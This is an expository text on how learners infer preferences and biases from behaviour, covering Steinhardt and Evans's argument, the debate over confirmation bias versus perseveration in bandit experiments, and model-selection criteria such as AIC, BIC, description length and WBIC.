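Steinhardt and Evans argue that a learner can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong preferences. In their example, someone does a boring job for 99 days to reach a goal on the hundredth. A wrong explanation can predict this person's behaviour better than one that is nearly right.

Suppose that in one model the person enjoys boring jobs and has a 99% chance of doing one each day. This model assigns the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0037. A second model has the correct goal but too low an estimate of the person's discipline, and it assigns each day's actual behaviour a probability of 90%. The probability of the whole record is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.000027. The record is therefore about 140 times as probable under the first model, which has the wrong preference. The second model would have the higher likelihood only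 if it assigned each day's behaviour a probability above about 94.6%.

The error would lead to a wrong prediction only in a situation that the learner hasn't seen, such as one where a short cut to the goal becomes available. The first model would predict that the person carries on with the boring job, but someone who cares only about the goal would take the short cut.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the details of real behaviour would favour a model with the right goal. For example, the way a student works might reveal that they are preparing for an exam, so a model that included this goal would predict the details better. They reply that a better explanation doesn't always predict better. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on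 trees. The analogy shows that a model can predict well without representing the underlying structure, but not how often this would happen when inferring preferences.

Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that works for everyone were available, perhaps because he denies the harm or expects to relapse whatever he does. A model in which he values smoking would predict his behaviour correctly in a wide range of situations, including many that never occur. Steinhardt and Evans think he may still not value it, and that people judge such cases from what they know about addiction. If he doesn't, even unlimited data from randomly chosen situations wouldn't lead a standard learner to the right answer.

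They conclude that predicting someone's actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for learning what the person values. It isn't necessary because a friend might know that Bob wants to quit smoking without being able to predict which days he will smoke. People's choices may reflect their values better after they have thought carefully, consulted experts or tried the options, so a learner could concentrate on predicting those choices. But it would have to assume that reflection brings choices closer to values, since careful and careless choices are both just behaviour to be explained.

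### Does a change in the estimate favour the richer model?

When adding a bias changes the inferred preferences, the new estimate can seem like a correction of the old one. Rohin Shah defends a version of this view in his introduction to Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. He writes that any specific model of human biases will probably be incomplete and inaccurate, but that it will do better than assuming people choose optimally, and that researchers can improve it as they notice failures. Andersen and colleagues make a similar case for their richer model, arguing that its lower Danish discount rates are closer to what economists consider reasonable. Stanley and colleagues argue for theirs on the grounds that the extra motives improved the fit by far more than the BIC penalty for adding them.

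A change in the estimate does show that the earlier result depended on an assumption about the missing bias. It doesn't show that the bias exists. For a linear model fitted by least squares, we can calculate the change exactly:

estimate without the bias − estimate with the bias = (C/A) × estimated size of the bias

The formula applies whether the estimated bias is real or caused by noise. Suppose someone with k = 0.1 trusts the promise completely and answers once at five days and once at ten, with an error of about 10% in each answer. A learner that adds doubt to its model will estimate q, the measure of doubt, with a standard error of about 0.36. If q can take either sign, adding it will typically move the estimate of k up or down by 0.231 × 0.36, or about 0.08. Real doubt of 20% moved it by less than 0.06. A large shift can therefore occur even when the person doesn't have the bias. Researchers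 who study how people learn have found a related problem, in which one habit of choice looks like a different bias.

A more plausible estimate is also limited evidence that a model is correct. If economists already believe that people discount at about 10% a year, a model that gives this figure will seem right to them, but a model with wrong assumptions might give it too. In the Danish experiments, the lotteries provided separate evidence of the curvature of utility, which is a better reason to accept the correction than the plausibility of the corrected discount rate.

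A richer model can give a worse estimate even when it is correct. In the earlier example, a person with k = 0.1 puts the chance of payment at 0.8 and answers once at each delay. The model that omits this doubt about payment has a typical error in k of only about 0.06, nearly all of it from the omission. The model that includes the doubt is correct, but its standard error for k is 0.085. In a linear model, adding a bias improves the estimates of the other parameters only if the bias is larger than the standard error of its estimate in the fuller model. More answers reduce that standard error but don't change the effect of the omission, so with about three or more answers at each delay, the model that includes doubt gives the more accurate estimate of k.

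## Can a model find a bias that is not there?

Omitting one bias from a model can distort the estimate of another, as well as the inferred preferences. Psychologists have argued about such a case for several years. Many experiments seem to show confirmation bias in how people learn from the results of their choices. Critics reply that the same choices could come from people without this bias who tend to repeat their earlier choices, or who learn less from each outcome as they gain experience.

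### The task and the claim

The usual experiment is a two-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A person chooses repeatedly between two options, and each pays with a probability that the person can only discover by trying. Researchers often describe the person's learning with a model called Q-learning. The person keeps an estimate Q of each option's value and revises it after seeing an outcome r:

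new Q = Q + η × (r − Q)

The difference r − Q is the surprise, and η is the learning rate. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, someone with Q = 0.5 and η = 0.2 raises Q to 0.6 after a win and lowers it to 0.4 after a loss. A softmax rule then turns the estimates for the two options into choice probabilities.

To allow for bias, researchers give good and bad surprises separate learning rates, η₊ and η₋. A person with a positivity bias has a higher rate for good surprises about the chosen option than for bad ones. In some experiments, participants also see what the rejected option would have paid. A person with a confirmation bias learns more from good surprises about the chosen option and from bad surprises about the rejected one.

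After Germain Lefebvre and colleagues reported a positivity bias, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) tested for both in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*. Twenty people saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and another 20 saw the outcomes of both options. In some pairs, both options gave a reward half the time. In others, one option was better throughout, or the better option became the worse one halfway through.

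The first group learned faster from good surprises than from bad ones (p = 0.03). In the second group this pattern reversed for the rejected option, as expected under confirmation bias (p ≈ 10⁻⁹). A model with separate learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes had the lowest BIC (155), compared with 179 for a model with a single rate and 165 for a model with perseveration instead of bias. The bias also appeared in every type of pair.

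Learning rates generally show the same asymmetry across contexts and species, not just in these 40 people, according to *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* suggests that such a bias might exist because giving extra weight to confirming outcomes may protect decisions from noise when the odds are stable.

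### Repetition that looks like biased learning

Suppose two people both value each of two options at 0.5. The first has learning rates of 0.5 for good surprises and 0.2 for bad ones, so a win raises the chosen option's value by 0.25 and a loss lowers it by 0.10. The second has a single learning rate of 0.35, so the value moves by 0.175 either way. This person also has a habit of repeating choices, which gives the last chosen option an extra 0.075. The total effect is again +0.25 after a win and −0.10 after a loss. If their choices are equally noisy, the two people are as likely as each other to repeat the choice after either outcome.

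Longer sequences can distinguish them. With a single rate of 0.35, the estimate is always 0.35 higher after a win than after a loss. With rates of 0.5 and 0.2, this difference is 0.275 if the preceding outcome was a win and 0.38 if it was a loss. Kentaro Katahira proposed in 2018 that researchers look for such interactions between past outcomes without fitting a learning model.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated people who had equal learning rates and a strong tendency to repeat choices (perseveration). Fitting a model without perseveration to these people's choices gave unequal learning-rate estimates. Fitting a model with perseveration but a single learning rate to simulated people who had unequal rates and no perseveration gave estimates that wrongly showed perseveration. A model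 with both features recovered the true parameters.

They then ran a version of Palminteri's task online with 143 people and reanalysed the original data. The table shows the p-value for each bias under three models that differ in how they treat perseveration.

| Perseveration in the model | Positivity bias, online | Confirmation bias, online | Positivity bias, original data | Confirmation bias, original data |
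|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Last choice only | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.19 | below 0.001 |
| Gradually fading effect of past choices | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.03 |

The perseveration model in the 2017 comparison included only the effect of the last choice, so it couldn't fit the effects of a habit that builds up over several choices. Unequal learning rates can produce similar effects because they give the favoured option a lead that lasts for many rounds. Once Sugawara and Katahira allowed for a gradual habit, both biases disappeared from the online data. The direct test for interactions between past outcomes also found no evidence of unequal learning rates in those data.

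Their results are less decisive for confirmation bias in the original data, where some evidence of it remained. Their model comparison also failed to select the correct model when they simulated people with both confirmation bias and perseveration in the version of the task that shows both outcomes. The perseveration model's better score with real people therefore doesn't rule out a confirmation bias.

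Adding perseveration to the model doesn't remove every asymmetry in learning. Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed data from 16 people in an experiment on risky choices by Yael Niv and colleagues. These people had learned more from bad surprises than from good ones. The difference remained when the model included perseveration (p = 0.012), which was estimated at almost zero.

### Learning less as experience grows

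A person who learns perfectly from the evidence can also look biased. Suppose this person starts out thinking that every payment probability is equally likely. After n outcomes from an option, including w wins, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of

(w + 1) / (n + 2)

The next outcome changes this estimate by exactly the surprise multiplied by 1/(n + 3). The person's learning rate is therefore 1/3 for the first outcome, 1/4 for the second and 1/23 for the twenty-first. The rate is the same for wins and losses, and it falls because each new outcome is a smaller share of the evidence.

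Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, simulated such people in a task that shows both outcomes, then fitted the usual model, which assumes constant learning rates. The fitted model showed both positivity bias and confirmation bias.

For example, suppose that after 20 rounds the left option has won 12 times and the right option 8 times, so the Bayesian estimates are 13/22 and 9/22. In a good round the left option wins and the right one loses, and in a bad round the reverse happens. The table gives the probability of choosing left next for four kinds of learner with the same choice noise (α = 10). All four start the first round with estimates of 0.5 and the twenty-first with the Bayesian estimates.

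| Learner | After a good 1st round | After a good 21st round | After a bad 21st round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 97% | 90% | 79% |
| Constant rate of 0.3 | 95% | 99% | 15% |
| Constant rate of 0.04 | 60% | 90% | 79% |
| Constant rates of 0.3 for confirming and 0.05 for disconfirming outcomes | 95% | 99% | 77% |

The Bayesian learner forms a preference quickly and keeps it after a setback. A learner with a constant learning rate of 0.3 also forms the preference quickly but switches after the setback, while one with a constant rate of 0.04 forms it too slowly. Of the learners with constant rates, only the one with a confirmation bias forms the preference quickly and keeps it. A researcher who considers only constant rates will therefore tend to find a bias.

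Godara explains the result through how often people switch between options. Suppose both options really pay with the same probability p, and let D be half the average squared gap between the two estimates. For an unbiased learner,

new D = (1 − η)² × D + p(1 − p) × η²

The first term pulls the estimates together, and the second reflects chance outcomes that push them apart. For a Bayesian and two options that each pay half the time, the typical gap reaches 0.25 after two rounds and is still 0.13 after 24. By then the learning rate is so low that closing the gap would take three or four bad rounds in a row, so the Bayesian rarely switches. Confirmation bias also reduces switching, but by keeping the estimates far apart.

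When Godara fitted Palminteri's human data, an unbiased model with a constant learning rate predicted too much switching, while the Bayesian model and the confirmation model both came fairly close. The Bayesian model had the better average BIC, at 22.1 compared with 23.3. The confirmation model fitted the choices better, and its BIC was worse only because it has two more parameters. BIC added about 3.2 points per parameter here. AIC, another common score, adds 2, and would favour the confirmation model, at 19.8 compared with 21.0. Godara suggests that people may combine some bias with declining learning rates, and doesn't conclude that they are Bayesian.

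Harada (2020) had also questioned the assumption of constant learning rates in an earlier study, *Learning From Success or Failure?*, in which 113 students made 100 choices from four decks of cards. Two decks paid $100 each time but had a 50% chance of a $250 loss, and the other two paid $50 with a 50% chance of a $50 loss. When the model assumed constant learning rates, the students showed a positivity bias, even after Harada added a term for repeated choices, but the bias disappeared when the rates could vary over time (p = 0.94).

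Comparing the two models for each student separately was inconclusive, favouring constant rates for 55 students and varying rates for 54. The varying rates also differ from a Bayesian's learning rates, because they depend on the size of recent surprises and can rise again after a large one. The study shows that the estimated bias depends on assuming constant rates, but not that the students' learning slowed with experience.

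### Habits of the hand

A model that doesn't allow for a preferred side may wrongly attribute a person's choices to perseveration, a habit of repeating the previous choice. If someone presses the right-hand button 70% of the time regardless of what they pressed before, they will press the same button twice in a row 58% of the time.

Colas, O'Doherty and Grafton (2024), in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, compared 72 models of how 69 people learned which of two buttons to press for each of four cues. "Hysteresis" here means any effect of earlier presses on the next one, whether it leads people to repeat or alternate. They found a significant side preference or hysteresis in 87% of participants. Of the 61 people who showed some learning, 41 tended to alternate.

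Leaving side preference and hysteresis out of a model can distort its estimates of learning. In simulations based on the good learners in one version of the task, the correlation between true and estimated learning rates was 0.76 with the full model and 0.29 with a model that omitted both effects. In the other version, the omission made little difference.

Colas and colleagues also tested whether confirmation bias could replace hysteresis, but it could not reproduce how people's choices depended on their last eight button presses. This is limited evidence against confirmation bias, because the same cue never appeared twice in a row. Confirmation bias would lead someone to repeat their response to a particular cue, not to press the same button for whatever cue came next. When Colas and colleagues kept hysteresis in their preferred model and added unequal learning rates, the score for good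 learners improved by 1.9 points in one version of the task and fell by 0.1 in the other. Their experiment therefore gives little evidence either way about unequal rates.

### Does the bias survive?

Palminteri answered the criticism about perseveration in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). He added a gradual habit to the model and reanalysed several experiments, some of which included forced choices. Adding the habit significantly reduced the estimated confirmation bias, but the bias remained when he pooled the experiments and differed significantly from zero in most of them. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, also report that a recent meta-analysis detected both unequal updating and perseveration in people.

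These results are a good reason not to attribute the whole effect to perseveration. They don't show whether declining learning rates explain the rest, because a person's learning can slow down without any habit of repeating choices.

The argument that confirmation bias is useful has a similar gap. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* cites research suggesting that the bias can improve an individual's decisions. Godara objects that such studies compare biased learners with unbiased learners whose learning rates stay constant. A constant rate works poorly for learning stable odds because the person never stops overreacting to recent outcomes. A bias that reduces this overreaction could help even if a declining rate would help more.

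Godara proposes an experiment based on what people come to believe about the options. If both options pay half the time, a Bayesian's estimates will approach 0.5. Someone with learning rates of 0.3 for confirming outcomes and 0.05 for disconfirming ones will come to value a favourite option at about 0.86 on average if they keep choosing it. The experimenter then trains the person separately on a third option and offers a choice between it and the favourite. If the new option pays 70% of the time, the Bayesian should usually prefer it, but someone who values it at 0.7 and the favourite at 0.86 should not.

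The training could spoil this test. If the biased person learns about the new option by choosing it, they will overrate it too, at about 0.93, and will also prefer it to the favourite. The experimenter could avoid this by telling people the new option's odds, as long as people believe those odds.

### What a non-zero parameter means

A significance test on a bias parameter checks whether the estimate is further from zero than chance would explain, assuming the rest of the model is correct. If the model omits something with effects similar to the bias, more data only makes a false result look more certain. In the version of the task that shows only the chosen outcome, the p-value for positivity bias was 0.03 with Palminteri's 20 participants and about 0.000006 with the 143 online participants. But the bias disappeared in those 143 people once the model included a gradual habit.

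Parameter recovery would not have revealed the problem. Palminteri and colleagues confirmed that their method could tell simulated people with biased learning rates from those without. But none of the simulated people had a habit of repeating choices or a learning rate that declined, so the check could not show how the method would classify people who did.

A bias that disappears when another parameter is added to the model may still be real, because the added parameter makes the estimate of the bias less precise. In Sugawara and Katahira's data, the estimated bias also became much smaller, so lost precision doesn't fully explain the change. Their result still depends on the model being right about how habits form and fade.

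The problem is harder for a learner trying to infer preferences. Researchers can reasonably assume that people in a bandit experiment want to win, but outside the laboratory, what people want is also unknown. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) criticises work on learning from imperfect behaviour for assuming that people's errors are temporary and will disappear with more data. It asks first whether a person's bias can be identified from their behaviour at all.

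Suppose someone keeps going back to a café after a bad meal. They may be discounting the bad meal because of confirmation bias, or returning out of habit. They may have had twenty good meals there and reasonably decided that one bad one doesn't change much. Or they may go to see a friend who works there and not care much about the food. A learner whose model includes only confirmation bias could estimate a large bias in any of these cases, and might then recommend a different café to someone who has good reasons to keep going back.

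## How much should a model pay for each added bias?

BIC favoured Godara's Bayesian model and AIC favoured the model with confirmation bias only because the two scores penalise each parameter by different amounts. Some penalty is necessary because a model with an extra bias includes the smaller model as the case where that bias is switched off. Its best fit is therefore never worse than the smaller model's, and is usually slightly better by chance.

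### What the criteria measure

Let L be the likelihood of the observed choices at a model's best-fitting parameter values, and let n be the number of choices. All logarithms are natural.

| Criterion | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | −2 log L + 2 × parameters | Which model will best predict new choices of the same kind? |
| Cross-validation | sum of log P(held-out choices, given estimates from the rest) | How well does the model predict choices that it wasn't fitted to? |
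| Marginal likelihood | average of P(choices, given θ) over the prior on θ | How probable were these choices before any fitting? |
| BIC | −2 log L + parameters × log n | Roughly the same question, for large samples |
| Minimum description length | −log L + C | How briefly can the model describe the choices, allowing for everything else it could have fitted? |

Here θ stands for all of a model's parameters, and C measures the model's flexibility. To find C, we find the highest likelihood the model can give to each record of choices the experiment could have produced, add up these likelihoods and take the logarithm of the sum.

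Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, distinguish criteria that aim at good prediction, such as AIC and cross-validation, from those that approximate Bayesian inference, such as BIC. If one of the candidate models is true, the probability that BIC selects the simplest true one approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. AIC has no such guarantee, because its penalty for each parameter doesn't increase with the amount of data. None of these criteria measures whether the inferred preferences are right.

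Halving AIC and BIC expresses their penalties in units of log-likelihood. The penalty for one extra parameter is then 1 under AIC and half of log n under BIC, which is 2.3 for 100 choices and 3.5 for 1,000. To improve AIC, a bias that adds one parameter must therefore make the observed choices at least 2.7 times as probable. To improve BIC, it must make them at least 10 times as probable with 100 choices and 32 times with 1,000.

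### Paying for a narrow fit

The marginal likelihood has no explicit charge for parameters, but it penalises a bias that fits only in a narrow range. Take the person who fully trusts a promised payment and names one amount for a five-day wait and one for a ten-day wait. With an error of about 10% in each answer, these give the discount constant k with a standard error of 0.017. The likelihood is high only near the best estimate, so averaging it over a uniform prior gives roughly

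L × (2.5 × standard error) / (width of the prior)

where 2.5 is √(2π), from the formula for the normal curve. If the prior on k runs from 0 to 1, the average is about 1/24 of L, which amounts to a charge of 3.2 in log-likelihood. The charge falls to 1.6 if the prior stops at 0.2 and rises to 5.5 if it extends to 10. The low score for temptation as an explanation of Alice's walk had the same cause.

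With 100 times as many answers, the standard error would be a tenth as large and the penalty would rise by log 10, or 2.3. BIC's penalty of ½ log n per parameter would rise by the same amount, because BIC keeps the part of the full penalty that grows with the data. It drops the rest, including the width of the prior. For just two answers, BIC's penalty would be 0.35 instead of 3.2.

A carelessly chosen prior can therefore determine the result of the comparison. Raising the upper limit of the prior on k from 1 to 10 hardly changes the estimate of k, but discounting then needs ten times as much support from the data to be included.

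One remedy is to take the prior from earlier research. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, argues that the parameter values a literature considers plausible are part of a theory. Someone who holds prospect theory expects people to misweight probabilities in a particular way, and would be surprised by most other curves the formula allows. Einsiedler took such values from a meta-analysis and tested three theories on certainty equivalents, the sure amounts people value as much as a gamble. With these values, prospect theory captured 66% as much of the predictable variation as it did when its parameters were fitted. Expected utility, which has no probability weighting, captured 85% as much. Disappointment aversion captured only 3% as much, so nearly all its success came from fitting.

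The literature's parameter values ruled out most of the conceivable behaviour that the theories' mathematical forms allowed, and those forms alone had ruled out little. A model with several biases whose parameters are confined to narrow, well-supported ranges might therefore be less flexible than a model with one bias whose parameters can take any value. But a range from one setting may not suit another, and Einsiedler found that the literature's values worked less well for losses than for gains.

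Einsiedler's measure penalises vague priors more heavily than the marginal likelihood does, because it averages prediction errors rather than probabilities. Suppose a theory gives equal prior probability to two parameter settings, one of which gives the observed choices a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.00001. The marginal likelihood is about 0.05, with a natural logarithm of −3.0, so including the bad setting only roughly halves the probability that the good setting gives alone. Einsiedler's measure averages the two logarithms instead, which gives −6.9.

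### Searching through many biases

A learner that can switch each of ten biases on or off has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 models to choose from. Suppose the person has none of these biases and their effects on the choices don't overlap. In a large sample, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding one irrelevant bias behaves like the square of a standard normal number. AIC admits the bias if this square is above 2, which happens 15.7% of the time. The chance that AIC admits at least one of the ten is therefore

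1 − 0.843¹⁰ = 0.82

With 100 choices, BIC favours adding a bias only if the squared z-score of its estimate is above 4.6. This happens 3.2% of the time for a bias that is absent. If ten biases are all absent and their estimates are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 28%.

The table also shows the cost of being strict, using a real bias whose true size is two standard errors.

| Rule | Gain in log-likelihood required | Chance of admitting at least one of ten irrelevant biases | Chance of admitting the real bias |
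|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.0 | 82% | 72% |
| BIC, 100 choices | 2.3 | 28% | 44% |
| BIC, 1,000 choices | 3.5 | 8% | 26% |
| Rule set to give 5% | 3.9 | 5% | 21% |

A stricter rule is more likely to miss a real bias that is a given number of standard errors from zero, but more data increases that number and makes the bias easier to detect. A bias that is two standard errors from zero with 100 choices would be about 6.3 standard errors from zero with 1,000, and BIC would almost always include it.

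An irrelevant bias that gets into the model will also look fairly large, because a bias needs a large estimate to be included. Its estimated size averages 1.9 standard errors under AIC, and 2.5 under BIC with 100 choices. If its effects overlap with those of the preferences, it will also shift the inferred preferences.

These figures assume that each bias can take either sign. The discount constant k can't be negative, so about half of the chance patterns would fit best with a negative k, and the model would leave it at zero. If all ten biases were like this, the chances of admitting at least one would fall to 56% for AIC and 15% for BIC with 100 choices. Overlapping effects also make false admissions less likely when no bias is real, but when one is real, the learner may admit a similar one instead.

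A Bayesian learner can use its prior on the models to penalize searching among many of them. Giving all 1,024 models the same prior probability implies that the person probably has about five of the ten biases and leaves less than 0.1% for having none, although it may look neutral. If the learner instead gives a 50% chance to the person having no bias, and treats the ten biases as independent and equally likely, each has a prior probability of 6.7%. This adds 2.6 to the penalty for each bias, on top of the penalty already included in the marginal likelihood.

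### Why counting parameters fails

AIC and BIC penalize any two models with the same number of parameters equally, even if one can fit far more patterns than the other. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, demonstrates this with two theories of risky choice that have two parameters each.

In Cueva's version of expected utility, a person with wealth ω who gains x has utility (ω + x)^α. In the rival theory, called dual theory, utility is proportional to the amount of money, but each probability p is replaced by exp(−δ(−log p)^γ). Cueva simulated 10,000 data sets from each theory, each with certainty equivalents for 50 gambles, and recorded how often each criterion selected the theory that produced the data.

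| True theory | Complexity C | AIC and BIC | Cross-validation | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1.88 | 48% | 68% | 99% |
| Dual theory | 5.12 | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

In expected utility, α and ω both affect risk aversion, so changing one has much the same effect as changing the other. In dual theory, δ raises or lowers the whole weighting curve while γ bends it, so the theory can fit many more patterns than expected utility can. As a result, it can often fit the noise in data generated by expected utility better than expected utility can. AIC and BIC penalise the two theories equally, so they favour whichever fits better. Under minimum description length, dual theory's complexity is 3.24 higher, so it is preferred only if it makes the data at least 26 times as probable as expected utility does.

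Cueva attributes cross-validation's poor result to unstable estimates. Because α and ω are hard to tell apart, their estimates change depending on which choices are left out, and so do the true theory's predictions. A wrong theory with steadier estimates may then predict better. If so, cross-validation may be a reasonable guide to prediction in a sample of this size, even though it selects the wrong theory.

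Complexity is easy to see in an experiment with few possible outcomes. Cueva reanalysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each of 96 people chose what to do as first mover and how to respond to either move by the other player, which gives eight possible plans. An altruism model with one parameter, plus noise, can make any of three plans virtually certain. The highest probabilities it can give the other five are between 0.125 and 0.41. The highest probabilities for all eight plans add up to 3.95, so C is log 3.95, or 1.37. A model of inequality aversion has two parameters, plus noise, but is slightly less flexible, with a total of 3.81 and a C of 1.34.

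Cueva let each person have their own parameter values and penalized complexity once per person. With this penalty, only two of the five models described the plans more briefly than treating all eight as equally likely. The better one's description was about 11% shorter. In that model, people care partly about what would happen if everyone acted as they do.

### The same bias in different experiments

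For larger experiments, adding up every possible record is impractical, so Cueva uses an approximation:

C ≈ (parameters / 2) × log(n / 2π) + log ∫ √det I(θ) dθ

I(θ) is the matrix of Fisher information per observation. The left-hand term counts parameters, as BIC does. The right-hand term is large if the model's predictions change a lot as its parameters vary, which depends both on the model and on the questions in the experiment. With a single parameter, the formula reduces to

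C ≈ log(range of the parameter, measured in standard errors / 2.5)

This penalty has the same form as the one in the marginal likelihood, with the parameter's allowed range in place of the prior's width. If an experiment can barely detect a bias, its parameter's range spans only a few standard errors, so the penalty for adding it is small.

Cueva shows this by comparing two one-parameter models in three experiments. One model has only curved utility and the other has only probability weighting, with δ fixed at 1. The balanced experiment uses prizes from 0 to 1 and probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. Another experiment narrows the prizes to between 0.3 and 0.7, and the third narrows the probabilities to between 0.32 and 0.42. The table shows how often each criterion recovered the true model.

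| Experiment | True model | Complexity C | Description length | AIC and BIC | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Curved utility | 2.50 | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Balanced | Probability weighting | 2.18 | over 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Narrow prizes | Curved utility | 0.19 | 99% | 88% | 56% |
| Narrow prizes | Probability weighting | 2.18 | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Narrow probabilities | Curved utility | 1.97 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
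| Narrow probabilities | Probability weighting | 0.04 | over 99% | 88% | 49% |

Probability weighting becomes almost undetectable in the last experiment because every curve of this kind leaves a probability of about 0.37 unchanged. With γ = 0.5, a person treats a probability of 0.1 as 0.22 but 0.4 as 0.38. People therefore give almost the same answers to questions about probabilities near 0.4, whatever their γ.

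A researcher can calculate C before collecting data. If two models have very different complexities in the planned experiment, AIC, BIC and cross-validation will tend to favour the more flexible one. The researcher can then change the questions instead of relying on a correction afterwards.

### Hyperbolic discounting and a more flexible rival

The same issue affects the choice between discounting curves. Cueva compares a general form of hyperbolic discounting with "constant sensitivity", which weights an outcome at delay t by exp(−(at)^b). Both have two parameters. Hyperbolic discounting can describe people who become more patient about delays further away, while constant sensitivity can also describe people who become less patient.

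In simulations with ten delays, complexity was 4.54 for the hyperbolic discounting model and 5.95 for the constant sensitivity model. When the data came from the hyperbolic model, AIC and BIC correctly identified it 62% of the time, cross-validation 58% and description length over 99%. When the data came from the constant sensitivity model, AIC and BIC correctly identified it over 99% of the time, and cross-validation and description length 90%.

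The constant-sensitivity data in that comparison had b = 1.4, which gives a pattern that hyperbolic discounting can't reproduce. Cueva also tried values of b up to 1, where the two curves can be very similar, and there description length tended to select hyperbolic discounting even though it was false. When two models make nearly the same predictions, minimum description length selects the simpler one whether or not it is true, so its high recovery rates depend partly on which parameter values the researcher simulates.

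Cueva then reanalysed an experiment in which 67 people had valued rewards at six delays, from three months to four years. Constant sensitivity had a log-likelihood of 54.15, hyperbolic discounting 53.85 and exponential discounting 50.21. AIC, BIC and cross-validation all selected constant sensitivity because its log-likelihood was 0.30 higher than hyperbolic discounting's. Description length selected hyperbolic discounting because constant sensitivity's complexity was 0.94 higher, which outweighed that lead. The net difference of 0.64 corresponds to odds of about 1.9 to 1, which is weak evidence for hyperbolic discounting over constant sensitivity. The analysis treats the 402 answers as independent reports from one representative person, although each person gave six of them.

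The choice of criterion matters more in the other reanalysis, which covers 179 people who each valued 50 gambles. Cueva fitted ten models to each person separately. This table shows how many people each criterion assigned to three of the models.

| Criterion | Probability weighting, one parameter | Probability weighting, two parameters | Prospect theory, four parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 86 | 56 | 15 |
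| BIC | 49 | 70 | 44 |
| AIC | 29 | 53 | 76 |
| Cross-validation | 26 | 43 | 78 |

A researcher using cross-validation would conclude that 78 of these people need the full version of prospect theory, while one using description length would conclude that 15 do. We don't know which count is closer to the truth, because these are real people and nobody knows their parameters.

The strict result for description length depends partly on an assumption about noise. If the noise in a person's answers could be arbitrarily small, the model could distinguish arbitrarily fine differences between answers, and its complexity would be infinite. Cueva therefore sets a minimum noise level of 1.4% of the gap between a gamble's two prizes, based on the spacing of the sure amounts that people chose from. Halving this minimum would add about 0.7 to the penalty for each further parameter.

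The smallest noise levels contribute most to the complexity, so people with noisy answers are penalised for distinctions that their answers could never support. Under Cueva's formula, the penalty for the four-parameter model is 14.3 higher than for a model with no preference parameters. If the learner knew that a person's noise was 10%, the level in the simulations of risky choice, the difference would be only about 9.4. Under BIC, it is 7.8. For people with noisy answers, much of the gap between description length and BIC therefore comes from not knowing the noise.

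### When the bias is absent

To find out whether someone has a bias, a learner has to consider the case where the bias is zero. The usual derivation of BIC can fail in that case.

Suppose a model includes the discount constant k and a foresight parameter s, which runs from 0 for a naive agent to 1 for a sophisticated one. If k = 0, the agent never changes its mind, so it has nothing to foresee and every value of s fits its choices equally well. Statisticians call a model singular if, as here, one parameter has no effect on the data at some value of another.

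BIC's derivation assumes that the likelihood falls away from a single peak in every direction, so that more data narrows the posterior for every parameter. When the true k is 0, the peak is a ridge along the whole range of s, and more data narrows the posterior only for k. If k affects choices at every level of foresight, the marginal likelihood then includes a penalty of about half of log n for the two parameters together, or 2.3 for 100 choices. BIC's penalty is log n, or 4.6. If the true k is above zero and the situations reveal foresight, the data can determine both parameters, and BIC's penalty is right for large samples.

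Drton and Plummer simulated a similar problem with a model that mixes two bell curves. Its three parameters are the two centres and the share of the data that comes from each curve. When the data came from two curves, the penalty in the marginal likelihood grew by about 1.49 for each unit of log n, close to the 1.5 in BIC. When the data came from a single curve, it grew by only about 0.81, and theory predicts 0.75 for large samples. BIC's penalty is therefore about twice as large as it should be when the extra curve isn't there.

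*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) replaces half the number of parameters with a quantity λ, so the penalty is λ log n. In the discounting example, λ is 1/2 if k = 0 and 1 if the data can determine both parameters. But the correct penalty then depends on whether the bias is real, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Estimating k first doesn't solve this, because λ jumps from 1/2 to 1 for any k above zero, however small.

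Watanabe's criterion, WBIC, avoids having to know λ. The learner calculates a posterior in the usual way, except that it raises the likelihood to the power 1/log n, and then averages the negative log-likelihood over this posterior:

WBIC = average of −log P(choices, given θ), with θ weighted by P(choices, given θ)^(1/log n) × prior

WBIC averages the negative log-likelihood over a posterior in which the likelihood is raised to the power 1/log n. For 100 choices this power is 0.22, which makes the posterior much wider than usual. Each parameter that the data restrict then adds about half of log n to the average. If k = 0, the foresight parameter can vary without making the fit worse, so it adds nothing. In ordinary models, WBIC agrees with BIC once both are in the same units.

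WBIC has a random error that can matter in small samples. In the discounting example with 100 choices, part of this error can have a standard deviation of up to about 1.1, while BIC's penalty is too large by 2.3.

Drton and Plummer propose a different correction, sBIC, which calculates the penalty under each possible truth, such as k = 0 or k above 0, and averages the resulting approximations with weights that depend on the data. This requires knowing λ in each case. Imai (2019) reports in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* that researchers consider sBIC better than WBIC when these values are known, but that mathematicians have worked out only a few. Imai proposes estimating the others by simulation.

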